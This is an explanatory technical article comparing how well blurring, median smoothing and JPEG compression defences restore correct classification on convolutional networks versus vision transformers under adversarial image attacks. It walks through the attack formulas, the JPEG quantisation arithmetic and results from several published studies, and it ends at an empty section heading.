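# Why blurring and JPEG compression defences work less well for vision transformers than for convolutional networks

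## Adversarial attacks, the two kinds of network, and how blurring and JPEG remove a perturbation

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. The change is often too faint for a person to notice, but it can turn a confident correct prediction into a confident wrong one. One defence that takes little computation is to blur the image slightly, or save it as a JPEG, before classifying it. This is called a preprocessing defence because every input goes through the same transformation before it reaches the classifier, which is left unchanged.

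Researchers developed the blurring and JPEG defences mainly between 2016 and 2018, on convolutional networks (CNNs), which classify an image by sliding small filters over it. Vision transformers, introduced in 2020, cut the image into square patches instead. In later side-by-side tests, blurring and JPEG restored the correct classification for far more attacked images on ResNet-type CNNs than on plain vision transformers. The proposed explanations concern the frequencies at which the attacks act, how transformers cut up and mix an image, the strength of the blurring or compression, and how the models were trained and attacked. All of these explanations depend on what an attack adds to an image and what blurring or JPEG removes.

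### Attacks and their budgets

The attacker adds a perturbation δ to a clean image x, so the classifier receives x + δ. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label.

Without some limit on δ the task would be trivial, since the attacker could paste in a different picture. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, state the untargeted problem as finding an image x′ such that

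g(x′) ≠ g(x) and Δ(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where g is the classifier, Δ a distance between images and ε the perturbation budget. Most work measures the distance in one of two ways:

- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, max |δᵢ|. An attacker with an L∞ budget may change every pixel of the image, but none by more than ε. Papers usually give ε in units of 1/255, which is one grey level of an ordinary 8-bit image.
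- The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, √(Σ δᵢ²). It limits the total size of the change and leaves the attacker free to spend it on a few pixels or on many.

A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, so changing each one by 4 grey levels produces a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 1,550. Attacks that minimise the L2 norm usually need only a small fraction of that, and this difference matters a good deal when a defence then filters the image.

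The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the simplest attack in common use. It computes the gradient of the training loss J with respect to the image, which gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel raises the loss, and then moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y)),

with y the correct label. One gradient computation is enough, and the result is a loud perturbation in which nearly every pixel has moved by exactly ε.

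Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step many times with a smaller step size α. In the notation of Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₜ, y))),

where Clip pulls any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the allowed range. The iterative FGSM (I-FGSM or iFGSM) and the basic iterative method (BIM) are nearly the same procedure. PGD in the strict sense adds a random starting point.

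The Carlini-Wagner attack works the other way round. It has no fixed budget to fill and looks for the shortest perturbation that does the job. In the L2 form that Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, use, it minimises

‖δ‖₂² + λ · max(−κ, Z_c − max Z_k),

where Z_c is the network's raw score for the class it originally gave and the inner maximum runs over the scores of all other classes. The second term stops falling once some other class leads by κ. With the usual choice κ = 0 there is nothing to gain from going further, so the attacked image ends up barely on the wrong side of the decision boundary. DeepFool, another attack from the same years, has the same aim and reaches it by treating the boundary as flat, stepping to the nearest point on it, and repeating.

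AutoAttack is a package of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. Shao and colleagues list them as two variants of PGD, a boundary-seeking attack (FAB), and Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only queries the classifier. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

In almost all early tests of filters, the attacker had the network and its weights but computed δ as if there were no filter. This is a defence-unaware attack, and Guo and colleagues call the setting "gray-box". An attacker who knows about the filter can include it in the computation, and then the defence mostly fails.

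### A ResNet and a ViT-B/16

A convolutional network computes each value in a layer from a small window of the previous layer, using the same weights at every position. ResNet50, the standard example, starts with 7×7 pixel windows and then uses windows of 3×3 or smaller. Its layers are grouped into blocks, and each block adds its input to its output. This shortcut, called a residual connection, makes it practical to train fifty layers. The grid of positions shrinks in stages from 224×224 to 7×7. The network then averages over the remaining 49 positions and computes the class scores from the average. Because every window is small, a value depends on distant parts of the image only after many layers.

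A plain vision transformer (ViT) first cuts the image into square patches. An image of H×W pixels gives HW/P² patches of P×P pixels, so in ViT-B/16, where 16 is the patch size, a 224×224 image gives 196 patches. Each patch holds 16·16·3 = 768 numbers. One linear map, shared by all patches, turns each patch into a token, a vector that also has 768 entries. Shao and colleagues point out that this map is a convolution with a 16×16 window and a stride of 16, so the windows never overlap.

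Twelve layers of self-attention then mix the tokens. Each layer updates every token with a weighted average over all the tokens, using weights it computes from the tokens of each image, so even the first layer can combine information from opposite corners of the image.

Some transformers, called hybrids, make their tokens differently from plain ones. ViT-B/16-Res takes its tokens from the feature maps of a ResNet50 rather than from raw pixels, and T2T-ViT repeatedly merges neighbouring tokens. Hybrids do not always behave like plain transformers under attack.

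### Blurring

A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel by a weighted average of its surroundings, with weights that fall off along a bell curve of standard deviation σ. Averaging is a linear operation, so a blur B satisfies

B(x + δ) = Bx + Bδ.

The classifier receives a blurred clean image, Bx, plus a blurred perturbation, Bδ. Whether the defence works depends on how much of the perturbation remains in Bδ and how much the blur has damaged the clean image in Bx. Xu and colleagues likewise say that any filter of this kind should undo the perturbation's effect on attacked images and leave predictions on clean images mostly unchanged.

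A Gaussian blur is a low-pass filter, which weakens fine patterns and keeps coarse ones. It multiplies the amplitude of stripes that repeat every p pixels by roughly exp(−2π²σ²/p²), where σ is the blur's standard deviation in pixels. With σ = 1, about 1 percent of the amplitude remains for stripes that alternate from one pixel to the next, 29 percent at a period of 4 pixels, 73 percent at 8 pixels, and 93 percent at 16 pixels. The same blur almost erases a fine checkerboard of ±4 grey levels but leaves a smooth variation of the same height across half the image almost unchanged.

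Blurring weakens the image's own patterns as much as it weakens attack patterns of the same size. With σ = 2, stripes with a period of 8 pixels keep 29 percent of their contrast, whether they belong to the attack or to the object in the image. The defence can therefore help only if the attack relies on finer patterns than the classifier needs to recognise the object. This condition is easier to meet with photographs, because most of their contrast lies in coarse patterns.

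The equation splits the input into two parts, but a classifier is not linear, so the accuracy lost to blur and the accuracy lost to the remaining δ cannot simply be added together. The network is less confident on a blurred image, so a surviving perturbation that would not change its prediction on a sharp image may be enough to change it on a blurred one. It is still useful to look at each loss separately.

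Median smoothing moves a window over the image, often 2×2 or 3×3 pixels, and replaces the pixel at its centre with the median of the values inside. Xu and colleagues class it as a form of "local smoothing", a name later work has also used for it. Extreme values have little effect on the median, so the filter is good at removing isolated black or white specks. It also keeps edges sharper than averaging would.

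Median smoothing is not linear. For example, three neighbouring pixels with values 10, 12 and 50 have a median of 12. Adding the perturbation +4, −4, 0 changes them to 14, 8 and 50, whose median is 14. The median of the perturbation alone is 0, so if the filter were linear, the result would still be 12. The split into surviving perturbation and damage to the clean image is therefore only an approximation for median smoothing, good in smooth parts of the image and poor near edges and texture.

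The rule does hold exactly in a perfectly flat region, where it reveals a weakness of median smoothing. FGSM moves nearly every pixel by +ε or −ε, and the median of nine such values is again +ε or −ε, whichever is in the majority. Median smoothing can therefore turn fine speckle into larger blotches without making it fainter, whereas a plain average of nine independent values of ±4 would typically be between 1 and 2 in size. The median works much better than the average against an attack that changes a few pixels a lot.

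### JPEG, step by step

JPEG was designed to make files smaller by discarding image detail that people do not notice. In *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017) used it as a defence, hoping it would also discard adversarial perturbations, which people do not notice either. The JPEG encoder works in five steps.

1. It converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel, Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, and two colour-difference channels, Cb and Cr. The weights in Y are positive and add up to one, so an attacker who may change each colour value by at most ε can change the brightness of a pixel by at most ε.
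2. It reduces the resolution of the colour channels. The widely used library code in libjpeg-turbo's *jcparam.c* keeps one colour value for every 2×2 pixels by default.
3. It cuts each channel into blocks of 8×8 values, subtracts 128 from each value, and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which writes the block as a sum of 64 cosine patterns running from coarse to fine.
4. It divides each of the 64 coefficients by the matching entry of a quantisation table.
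5. It rounds the results to whole numbers.

What follows is lossless packing. To decode, the software multiplies the whole numbers by the table entries again and inverts the transform.

For a block with values f(i, j), the coefficient of the pattern with vertical frequency u and horizontal frequency v, each from 0 to 7, is

F(u, v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σᵢ Σⱼ f(i, j) cos[(2i+1)uπ/16] cos[(2j+1)vπ/16],

with C(0) = 1/√2 and C = 1 otherwise. The JPEG standard, ITU's *Information Technology* (1992), accordingly defines a DCT coefficient as the amplitude of one cosine pattern. F(0, 0) is eight times the mean of the block. F(7, 7) belongs to a pattern close to a one-pixel checkerboard.

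The transform in step 3 is linear and loses no information. In *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples*, Aydemir, Temizel and Temizel (2018) conclude that, colour conversion aside, only quantisation removes information. That overlooks the reduced colour resolution, which applies at every quality setting. Das and colleagues found that their biggest gains against DeepFool came from saving at quality 100, where the quantisation is finest, and they suspect that DeepFool puts much of its perturbation into the colour channels.

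The quality setting Q determines the values in the table. Annex K of the standard, ISO/IEC's *Examples and guidelines* (1993), gives one sample table for brightness and one for colour, based on experiments on what people can see, with a warning that they do not suit every application. In practice they became the default. The brightness table starts at 16 for the coarsest coefficient and ends at 99 for the finest, though its largest entry, 121, comes slightly earlier. libjpeg-turbo multiplies every entry by a percentage, which is 200 − 2Q for Q of 50 or more and 5000/Q below that, and rounds to a whole number. Each result is the step size for one coefficient, which can only be a multiple of that step after decoding.

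Suppose an attacker has an L∞ budget of ε = 4 grey levels. The DCT preserves Euclidean length, so the squared changes in the 64 coefficients have the same sum as the squared changes in the 64 pixels, which is at most 64 · 4² = 1,024. No single coefficient can therefore change by more than √1,024 = 32. The coarsest coefficient reaches this limit when the attacker brightens the whole block by 4. The finest coefficient can change by at most about 26, because its cosine pattern has uneven heights.

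At Q = 65 the percentage is 70, and the steps are 11 for the coarsest coefficient and 69 for the finest. In a flat mid-grey block, every coefficient starts at zero. A change of 32 in the coarsest coefficient is 2.9 steps, which JPEG rounds to 3, so the decoded change is 33. Even a change of 32 in the finest coefficient would be less than half a step, so JPEG would round it to 0 and remove it. At Q = 25 the percentage is 200, and the steps are 32 and 198.

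| | Coarsest coefficient | Finest coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Entry in the brightness table | 16 | 99 |
| Largest change at ε = 4 | 32 | about 26 |
| Step at Q = 65 | 11 | 69 |
| What remains of that change at Q = 65 | 33 | 0 |
| Step at Q = 25 | 32 | 198 |
| What remains of that change at Q = 25 | 32 | 0 |

Lowering Q from 65 to 25 does not remove a perturbation that uses its whole budget to brighten the block, but it can remove weaker brightening. For example, brightening the block by one grey level changes the coarsest coefficient by 8. That is more than half a step at Q = 65 (5.5), so the change survives, but less than half a step at Q = 25 (16), so rounding removes it.

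Lowering the quality makes a large difference between the two corners of the table. At Q = 65, 20 of the 64 brightness coefficients have steps so large that no perturbation within ε = 4 can move them off zero. At Q = 25, 44 of them do. The colour channels lose more because their table reaches 99 at the fifth entry of the first row.

These are worst cases, in which all the perturbation's energy is in one coefficient. An FGSM perturbation with its energy spread evenly over all 64 coefficients would change each by about 4, which at Q = 65 is less than half a step for 60 of them. On a flat block, JPEG would therefore remove nearly all of the perturbation. The part that survives is what the attack concentrates in the few low-frequency coefficients with small steps.

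All of this assumes that the image's own coefficient is near zero, which is often untrue in a block full of texture. At Q = 65, JPEG rounds the finest coefficient to a multiple of 69, so a clean value of 30 becomes 0. If the perturbation adds 26, the total of 56 rounds to 69, and the change grows from 26 to 69. Rounding either deletes a small change or enlarges it to a whole step, and the two outcomes cancel on average when coefficients are spread evenly between two steps. JPEG removes perturbations because most fine coefficients in most photographs are close to zero. Where they are not, it adds noise of its own and leaves much of the attack in place. As with median smoothing, the split between surviving perturbation and damage to the clean image is only approximate.

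### What the filters did for convolutional networks, 2016–2018

Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy ran the first of these tests in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016), using OverFeat, a network with five convolutional and three fully connected layers. They attacked the ImageNet validation images with FGSM and saved the results as JPEGs at Q = 75. JPEG raised accuracy from 23 to 48 percent at ε = 1, from 11 to 26 percent at ε = 5, and from 9 to 17 percent at ε = 10. Accuracy on clean images was 58 percent.

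They wrote that they did not yet understand why small perturbations were reversible, but the arithmetic above partly explains it. At ε = 1, no coefficient can change by more than 8, which at Q = 75 is less than half a step for 43 of the 64 brightness coefficients. At ε = 5, the limit is 40, and no step in the table is large enough to guarantee removal.

They also tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have worked as well. They took the change that JPEG makes to each attacked image, shuffled its values at random and added the shuffled version to the image instead. Accuracy at ε = 1 fell to 7 percent, compared with 23 percent with no treatment. JPEG therefore helped because of the direction in which it changed the image, not because any change of that size would disrupt the perturbation.

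*SHIELD* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018) provides the most useful numbers from the period. It tested several filters at several strengths on one network, ResNet-v2 50, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The attacker knew the network but not the filter. The table shows some of the accuracies in percent.

| Filter | Clean images | Carlini-Wagner L2 | I-FGSM, ε = 4 | FGSM, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
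| None | 75.59 | 10.29 | 7.49 | 18.40 |
| JPEG, Q = 100 | 74.95 | 74.37 | 52.52 | 44.00 |
| JPEG, Q = 60 | 72.97 | 72.46 | 60.74 | 49.33 |
| JPEG, Q = 20 | 67.72 | 67.32 | 62.43 | 55.81 |
| Median, 3×3 | 71.05 | 70.44 | 60.09 | 51.06 |
| Median, 5×5 | 58.48 | 58.19 | 53.59 | 49.71 |

The clean column shows how much accuracy is lost to the filter itself, and the gap between it and an attack column shows roughly how much more is lost to the surviving perturbation. Against I-FGSM, that gap is 22 points at Q = 100 and only 5 at Q = 20. The 5×5 median filter also reduces the gap to 5 points, so it neutralises the attack about as well as the strongest JPEG setting. However, it lowers accuracy on clean images by 17 points, and the total loss is larger than with the 3×3 window. Das and colleagues left out larger windows because they performed so badly.

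In the Carlini-Wagner column, the mildest possible JPEG setting raises accuracy from 10 to 74 percent, mostly because the attack had changed the images so little. Relative to the length of the image, its perturbations were about twenty times shorter than those of I-FGSM, and with κ = 0 they stop right at the decision boundary, where a slight change can move the image back across it. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, give the same reason for the success of median smoothing. A 2×2 window raised a small CIFAR-10 network's accuracy against untargeted attacks from 0 to between 66 and 71 percent, and lowered its clean accuracy from 78.3 to 73.0 percent. A high recovery rate, meaning the share of attacked images that the network classifies correctly after the filter, is hard to interpret without knowing how large the perturbation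 was.

The larger tests in *Feature Squeezing* show the same pattern. Xu and colleagues attacked MobileNet, a compact convolutional network for phones, on 100 ImageNet pictures that it had classified correctly. A 3×3 median filter raised average accuracy across nine attacks from 2.78 to 67.22 percent, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 69.70 to 62.10 percent. Its effect varied widely between attacks. Against the Carlini-Wagner attacks it recovered between 73 and 81 percent of the images, with the best result against the version that changes very few pixels. Against FGSM it recovered only 33 percent, although the attack could change each pixel by only about two grey levels. One would expect this from a filter that discards isolated outliers and otherwise follows the majority of pixels in each window.

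The best amount of compression depends on the size of the attack. Aydemir and colleagues attacked Inception v3, another convolutional network, and compressed 1,000 images to four levels of fidelity, measured by peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (lower means more distortion). Against FGSM at ε = 5, accuracy was 22 percent without compression. It rose to 37 percent at 31 dB and 50 percent at 28 dB, stayed there at 25 dB, and fell to 38 percent at 23 dB. At ε = 20, 23 dB gave the highest accuracy of the four levels, but that was only 36 percent. Akhtar and Mian's survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes a major limitation of compression defences in general, which is that strong compression reduces accuracy on clean images while weak compression often leaves the perturbation in place.

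Retraining the network on filtered images eases that trade-off, because the network learns to classify images that contain the artefacts. In *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, Das and colleagues trained nine copies of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 images, each at a different JPEG quality, and combined their predictions by voting. Accuracy under FGSM was 28.97 percent for the original network and 79.57 percent for the ensemble, with no loss on clean images. The later SHIELD system combined four retrained networks with a randomly chosen quality for each 8×8 block, and reached 65.63 percent accuracy against I-FGSM, about 3 points better than any single JPEG setting. These are not strictly preprocessing defences, because they also change the classifier.

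Guo and colleagues found JPEG less effective. They attacked ResNet50 and compared five transformations, including JPEG at Q = 75. Averaging the network's predictions over 30 random crops gave the right answer for 40 to 60 percent of attacked images. Two more elaborate methods, which rebuild the image from a random subset of its pixels or from patches of clean photographs, gave the right answer for 30 to 40 percent. JPEG was a weak defence when the networks had been trained on transformed images and the attacker had access to those networks but not to the transformation.

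Researchers who worked on filters such as blurring and JPEG compression agreed that the choice of classifier hardly mattered. Guo and colleagues describe input transformations as "model-agnostic". Das and colleagues count JPEG's not requiring knowledge of the model as an advantage, and Xu and colleagues write that feature squeezing "can be used with any classification model". This is true in the sense that any image classifier will accept a blurred or compressed image.

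Blurring and JPEG compression may not help every classifier equally. The attacker computes δ from the gradients of a particular network, so a different network may get a perturbation that a given filter removes less well, and it may also cope better or worse with the filtered image. Guo and colleagues suspected, for example, that cropping did so well partly because their ResNet50 had been trained on random crops but not on the other transformations. OverFeat, MobileNet, Inception, the ResNets and the small networks used on CIFAR-10 are all convolutional, so the experiments on them did not test whether other kinds of classifier benefit equally.

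## What the side-by-side tests found

Two studies attacked both kinds of network, put the same filters in front of them, and counted the images each then classified correctly. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021) tested ten networks with five filters. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (Räber, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) compared one ResNet with one vision transformer behind JPEG. In both studies, JPEG restored the correct classification of more images for the ResNet under strong attacks. The size of the difference varied widely, and some results from another, smaller test in 2025 go the other way.

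All the results in this section come from defence-unaware attacks.

### Ten networks behind the same filters

Aldahdooh and colleagues collected 1,000 images from the ImageNet validation set that all ten networks classified correctly. Every network therefore started at 100 percent accuracy, and any later error came from the attack or the filter. The selection favours easy images, since even VGG16, the weakest of the ten, had to classify each one correctly.

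Three of the networks are plain transformers: ViT-S/16, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16, with 8, 12 and 24 layers. They were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger dataset, and then fine-tuned on the usual 1,000 classes. ResNet50 and ResNeXt50, a variant whose blocks contain many parallel branches, were trained only on the 1,000 classes. The two families have similar accuracy on clean images, with 81.8 percent for ViT-B/16 and 79.0 percent for ResNet50.

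The attack was PGD with ε = 4 grey levels, in at most ten steps of ε/10 each. It used each network's own gradients, so each network had its own set of 1,000 attacked images. The researchers then applied either a 3×3 median filter or JPEG at Q = 65. They report errors, and the table adds the recovery rate (100 minus the error), both as percentages.

| Network | Error, no filter | Error after median | Recovery, median | Error after JPEG | Recovery, JPEG |
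|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 99.9 | 96.3 | 3.7 | 91.8 | 8.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.5 | 97.2 | 2.8 | 90.2 | 9.8 |
| ViT-L/16 | 98.8 | 96.5 | 3.5 | 88.2 | 11.8 |
| ResNet50 | 98.7 | 61.4 | 38.6 | 27.9 | 72.1 |
| ResNeXt50 | 98.4 | 56.3 | 43.7 | 22.5 | 77.5 |

After JPEG compression, ResNet50 correctly classified 72 percent of its attacked images, while ViT-B/16 correctly classified only 10 percent. After median smoothing, the figures were 39 percent for ResNet50 and 3 percent for ViT-B/16. These rates include the few images on which the attack had failed even without a defence, 13 for ResNet50 and 5 for ViT-B/16.

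These gaps are too large to be explained by chance in which images were chosen. A proportion p measured on n images has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). With n = 1,000, that is 1.4 points for ResNet50's 72.1 percent and 0.9 points for ViT-B/16's 9.8 percent. Treating the two measurements as independent gives a 95 percent interval of 62.3 ± 3.3 points for the JPEG gap. But the 2-point advantage of ViT-L/16 over ViT-B/16 is within the margin of error.

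This calculation covers only the images. The tests used one set of trained weights per architecture and compared three closely related transformers with two closely related convolutional networks. Another training run could move the figures by more than 3 points, and no formula gives the size of that uncertainty.

Aldahdooh and colleagues conclude that plain transformers "are not responding" to filters that mainly reduce high frequencies. That is nearly right for median smoothing, which added 2 to 4 points to the transformers' accuracy, but JPEG compression added 8 to 11 points, a small but real gain. Recovery also varied within both groups of networks. Hybrid transformers recovered much better than plain ones with JPEG compression, and VGG16 recovered much worse than the ResNets.

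The JPEG result for ResNet50 roughly matches earlier work on convolutional networks. In the SHIELD tests, JPEG at Q = 60 restored a ResNet of the same depth to about 80 percent of its clean, unfiltered accuracy against I-FGSM at ε = 4. The median result is less expected, because a 3×3 median filter did as well as JPEG in those tests but recovered only about half as many images as JPEG here. The networks had different weights and the attacks had different settings, and median smoothing may be more sensitive to such details. If the median filter had worked as well on this ResNet as on SHIELD's, the gap between convolutional networks and transformers would have been even larger.

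Aldahdooh and colleagues report the same pattern for AutoAttack, averaged over budgets of 1, 2 and 4 grey levels. They also report an exception in which median smoothing worked against the L2 form of the Carlini-Wagner attack.

### JPEG on ten easy classes

Räber, Plesner and colleagues tested the ResNet50 and ViT-B/16 that come with the PyTorch software library on the 3,925 validation images of Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes. On clean images, ResNet50 was right 99.8 percent of the time and ViT-B/16 99.9 percent. The researchers tried eight JPEG settings and chose Q = 25 for the main tests. At that setting, compression alone lowered either network's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

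Räber and colleagues call an attack "black-box" when the attacker does not pass gradients through the compression step. The name is misleading because this attacker still uses the classifier's gradients at every step of the attack, and a black-box attacker usually has no access to them. Guo and colleagues call this setting "gray-box", but Aldahdooh and colleagues use that term for an attacker who knows the training data but not the network and has to attack a substitute. The "black-box" results of Räber and colleagues are comparable with the 2021 table because both come from defence-unaware attacks.

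The main attack was iFGSM, run for ten steps, each a quarter of the maximum allowed perturbation. The accuracies below are percentages from the paper's appendix.

| Budget ε | ResNet50, no filter | ResNet50, JPEG | ViT-B/16, no filter | ViT-B/16, JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1 | 99.4 | 15.8 | 97.5 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 99.2 | 3.5 | 89.5 |
| 6 | 5.2 | 98.9 | 1.3 | 74.6 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 98.5 | 0.6 | 56.5 |
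| 10 | 3.1 | 97.9 | 0.4 | 39.5 |
| 12 | 2.4 | 97.1 | 0.2 | 26.3 |

At ε = 2, JPEG compression restored the correct classification of nearly every image for both networks. The gap between them was 10 points at ε = 4, 42 points at ε = 8 and 71 points at ε = 12, because JPEG continued to work almost as well for ResNet50 as the attack grew stronger but lost most of its benefit for the transformer. A test at a single small ε would have missed most of this difference.

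The transformer's 56.5 percent accuracy was measured on 3,925 images, so its 95 percent margin of error is about ±1.6 points. The paper's comparison of JPEG qualities includes the same setting, and there the transformer's accuracies at ε = 4, 8 and 12 were 89.8, 56.1 and 26.4 percent. The two sets of figures differ by at most 0.4 points.

Starting the attack from a random point, as PGD does, changed little. At ε = 8, accuracy after JPEG compression was 98.6 percent for ResNet50 and 64.6 percent for ViT-B/16. At ε = 12, it was 97.5 percent for ResNet50 and 35.2 percent for ViT-B/16.

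The single-step attack FGSM produced a much smaller difference, partly because it was weak on these images. At ε = 8 and with no filter, ResNet50 still classified 92.9 percent of the attacked images correctly and the transformer 83.1 percent. JPEG raised these figures to 97.9 and 88.5 percent. Both networks gained about 5 points, but ResNet50 had fewer errors to begin with, so JPEG eliminated 70 percent of its errors and only 32 percent of the transformer's.

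The difference disappeared under the two attacks that look for a minimal perturbation. The Carlini-Wagner attack (κ = 0) cut unfiltered accuracy to 5.1 percent for ResNet50 and 0.5 percent for ViT-B/16, but JPEG compression raised it to 99.6 and 99.5 percent. Under DeepFool, accuracy after JPEG was 99.5 and 99.6 percent. Räber and colleagues suggest that these attacks are easier to defend against because their perturbations are minimal, much as Xu and colleagues had argued for median smoothing. These results and the exception in the 2021 study limit the claim considerably. The transformer's disadvantage appears when an attack uses a fixed perturbation budget to push the image well into a wrong class, but it need not appear when the attack stops at the decision boundary.

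### From Imagenette to ImageNet

Imagenette's ten easy classes make it a lenient test, so Räber and colleagues repeated some of the experiments on 1,000 random ImageNet images. Both networks started at about 80 percent accuracy on these images. JPEG compression reduced ResNet50's clean accuracy more than the transformer's, and all the defences weakened more visibly than on Imagenette as the attack budget grew. The general pattern under attack was the same on both datasets.

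The same group then ran a larger comparison. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, tested the same two architectures, mostly on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with ten-step PGD. On clean images that had gone through JPEG, ResNet50 reached 70.3 percent and ViT-B/16 74.8 percent. On attacked images that had gone through JPEG, the accuracies were:

- 65.7 percent for ResNet50 and 36.9 percent for ViT-B/16 at ε = 4
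- 60.8 and 15.3 percent at ε = 8
- 49.5 and 1.7 percent at ε = 16

At the smallest of these budgets, ResNet50 kept 93 percent of the accuracy it had on clean compressed images, and the transformer kept 49 percent. At the largest budget, ResNet50 kept 70 percent and the transformer kept 2 percent.

In these tests, JPEG lowered accuracy on clean images less for the transformer than for the ResNet. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) also reports a smaller drop for the transformer, with JPEG lowering clean accuracy from 80.1 to 66.3 percent for ResNet-50 and from 80.0 to 70.7 percent for ViT-B/16. (That paper applies its attacks after compression, so it does not test JPEG as a defence.) The transformer's low recovery of accuracy on attacked images must therefore come mainly from the part of the perturbation that JPEG leaves in place, or from the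 way the network reacts to it.

Aldahdooh and colleagues did not report how well the transformers classify clean images after median smoothing, so the same check isn't possible for that filter. A 3×3 median filter lowered the accuracy of SHIELD's ResNet by fewer than 5 points, and it would have to harm a transformer far more to account for a recovery rate of 3 percent.

ResNet50 did better than ViT-B/16 in all three studies, but the margins varied too much for a single figure to describe how much worse the defence works for transformers in general. Under PGD at ε = 4, ResNet50's lead after JPEG was 62 points in the 2021 test, 8 points on Imagenette and 29 points on ImageNet. The Imagenette and ImageNet studies, both from 2025, used the same PGD settings, so ImageNet's harder classification task probably accounts for much of the difference between them. The 2021 test used milder compression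 than the Imagenette test (Q = 65 instead of 25), which leaves more of the perturbation in the image.

### A test with mixed results

*DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) proposed a defence made of small trained filters and compared it with JPEG and other methods. The tests using attacks that did not account for the defence cover two convolutional networks, ResNet-v2-50 and Inception-v3, and two plain transformers, ViT-B/16 and DeiT-S, a smaller model designed to need less training data. The attacks had a budget of ε = 4, and PGD ran for 40 steps. The table gives some of the accuracies after JPEG, in percent.

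| Network | PGD, Q = 75 | PGD, Q = 50 | AutoAttack, Q = 50 | Square Attack, Q = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-v2-50 | 35.45 | 41.27 | 8.99 | 8.47 |
| Inception-v3 | 6.88 | 37.57 | 7.64 | 5.65 |
| DeiT-S | 2.65 | 19.05 | 28.57 | 66.14 |
| ViT-B/16 | 8.47 | 35.45 | 38.10 | 58.73 |

Under PGD at Q = 75, the ResNet again did far better than either transformer, but Inception-v3, also a convolutional network, did about as badly as ViT-B/16. At Q = 50, Inception-v3 caught up with the ResNet, and ViT-B/16 nearly did. The ResNet's advantage also depended on which gradient attack was used. Under MI-FGSM, a relative of PGD that carries momentum from one step to the next, JPEG at Q = 75 left ResNet-v2-50 at 6.88 percent and ViT-B/16 at 6.35 percent.

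The last two columns reverse the usual order. For Square Attack, which only queries the classifier, the likely reason is that the attack often failed against the transformers. Their accuracy hardly changed between Q = 75 and Q = 50, as expected if many of the images had never fooled them. Guesmi and Shafique do not give the unfiltered accuracies needed to check this. The same explanation is less likely for AutoAttack, which at this budget normally fools an ordinary classifier on almost every image. The AutoAttack result conflicts with the conclusion that Aldahdooh and colleagues drew for the same attack.

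Most of the percentages in this table are multiples of 1/189, which suggests a test set of 189 images and a margin of error of up to ±7 points on each figure. The 6-point gap between ResNet-v2-50 and ViT-B/16 under PGD at Q = 50 could therefore easily be noise, but the 27-point gap at Q = 75 is too large to be explained that way.

The ResNet's results are also odd in themselves. Its accuracy on clean images after JPEG at Q = 50 is 45 percent, whereas SHIELD's ResNet-v2 50 reached 73 percent at Q = 60. At Q = 75, the ResNet in this test classified 74 percent of images correctly after FAB, the boundary-seeking attack, but only 63 percent of clean ones. An attack should not make images easier to classify, so something else must have differed between those two measurements, and it may have affected the rest of the row.

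Even with these doubts, the test is a useful warning against generalising from ResNet50 to all convolutional networks, or from PGD to all attacks.

### Robustness without a filter

Aldahdooh and colleagues also conclude that vision transformers are more robust than convolutional networks when there is no filter. This is consistent with their finding that filters help plain transformers less. Robustness without a filter depends on how large a perturbation the attacker needs, while the recovery rate depends on whether a perturbation that has already succeeded still succeeds after filtering. A network could therefore take a large perturbation to fool and still often misclassify the perturbed image after filtering.

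The evidence is mixed on whether transformers are more robust than convolutional networks when no filter is used. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) tested attacks that could change each pixel by at most one grey level. Transformers trained only on the usual ImageNet classes withstood these attacks better than ResNets of similar size, especially PGD. With pretraining on ImageNet-21k, the ResNets did better against FGSM, but the transformers still did better against PGD. Larger models also tended to be more robust.

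Aldahdooh and colleagues' own PGD results at one grey level also show no consistent advantage for either family. ViT-S/16 was the hardest to fool, while the ResNets were about as hard to fool as ViT-L/16 and harder than ViT-B/16.

Räber and colleagues judged their transformer the less robust of the two networks in the Imagenette tests, but the ranking depends on the perturbation budget. In the table's unfiltered columns, the transformer was ahead at ε = 2 and behind from ε = 4 onwards. The ranking can also change with the attack. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier*, PGD left ResNet-50 with 9.7 percent accuracy and ViT-B/16 with 5.1 percent, while AutoAttack left them with 3.8 and 5.9 percent.

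This has little bearing on the recovery rates in the 2021 table. At ε = 4, all ten networks had error rates of at least 98.4 percent before filtering, so hardly any of the later accuracy could come from images that had resisted the attack. If the transformers had resisted more often, their accuracy after filtering would have been higher and the gap would have looked smaller.

### What the comparisons leave out

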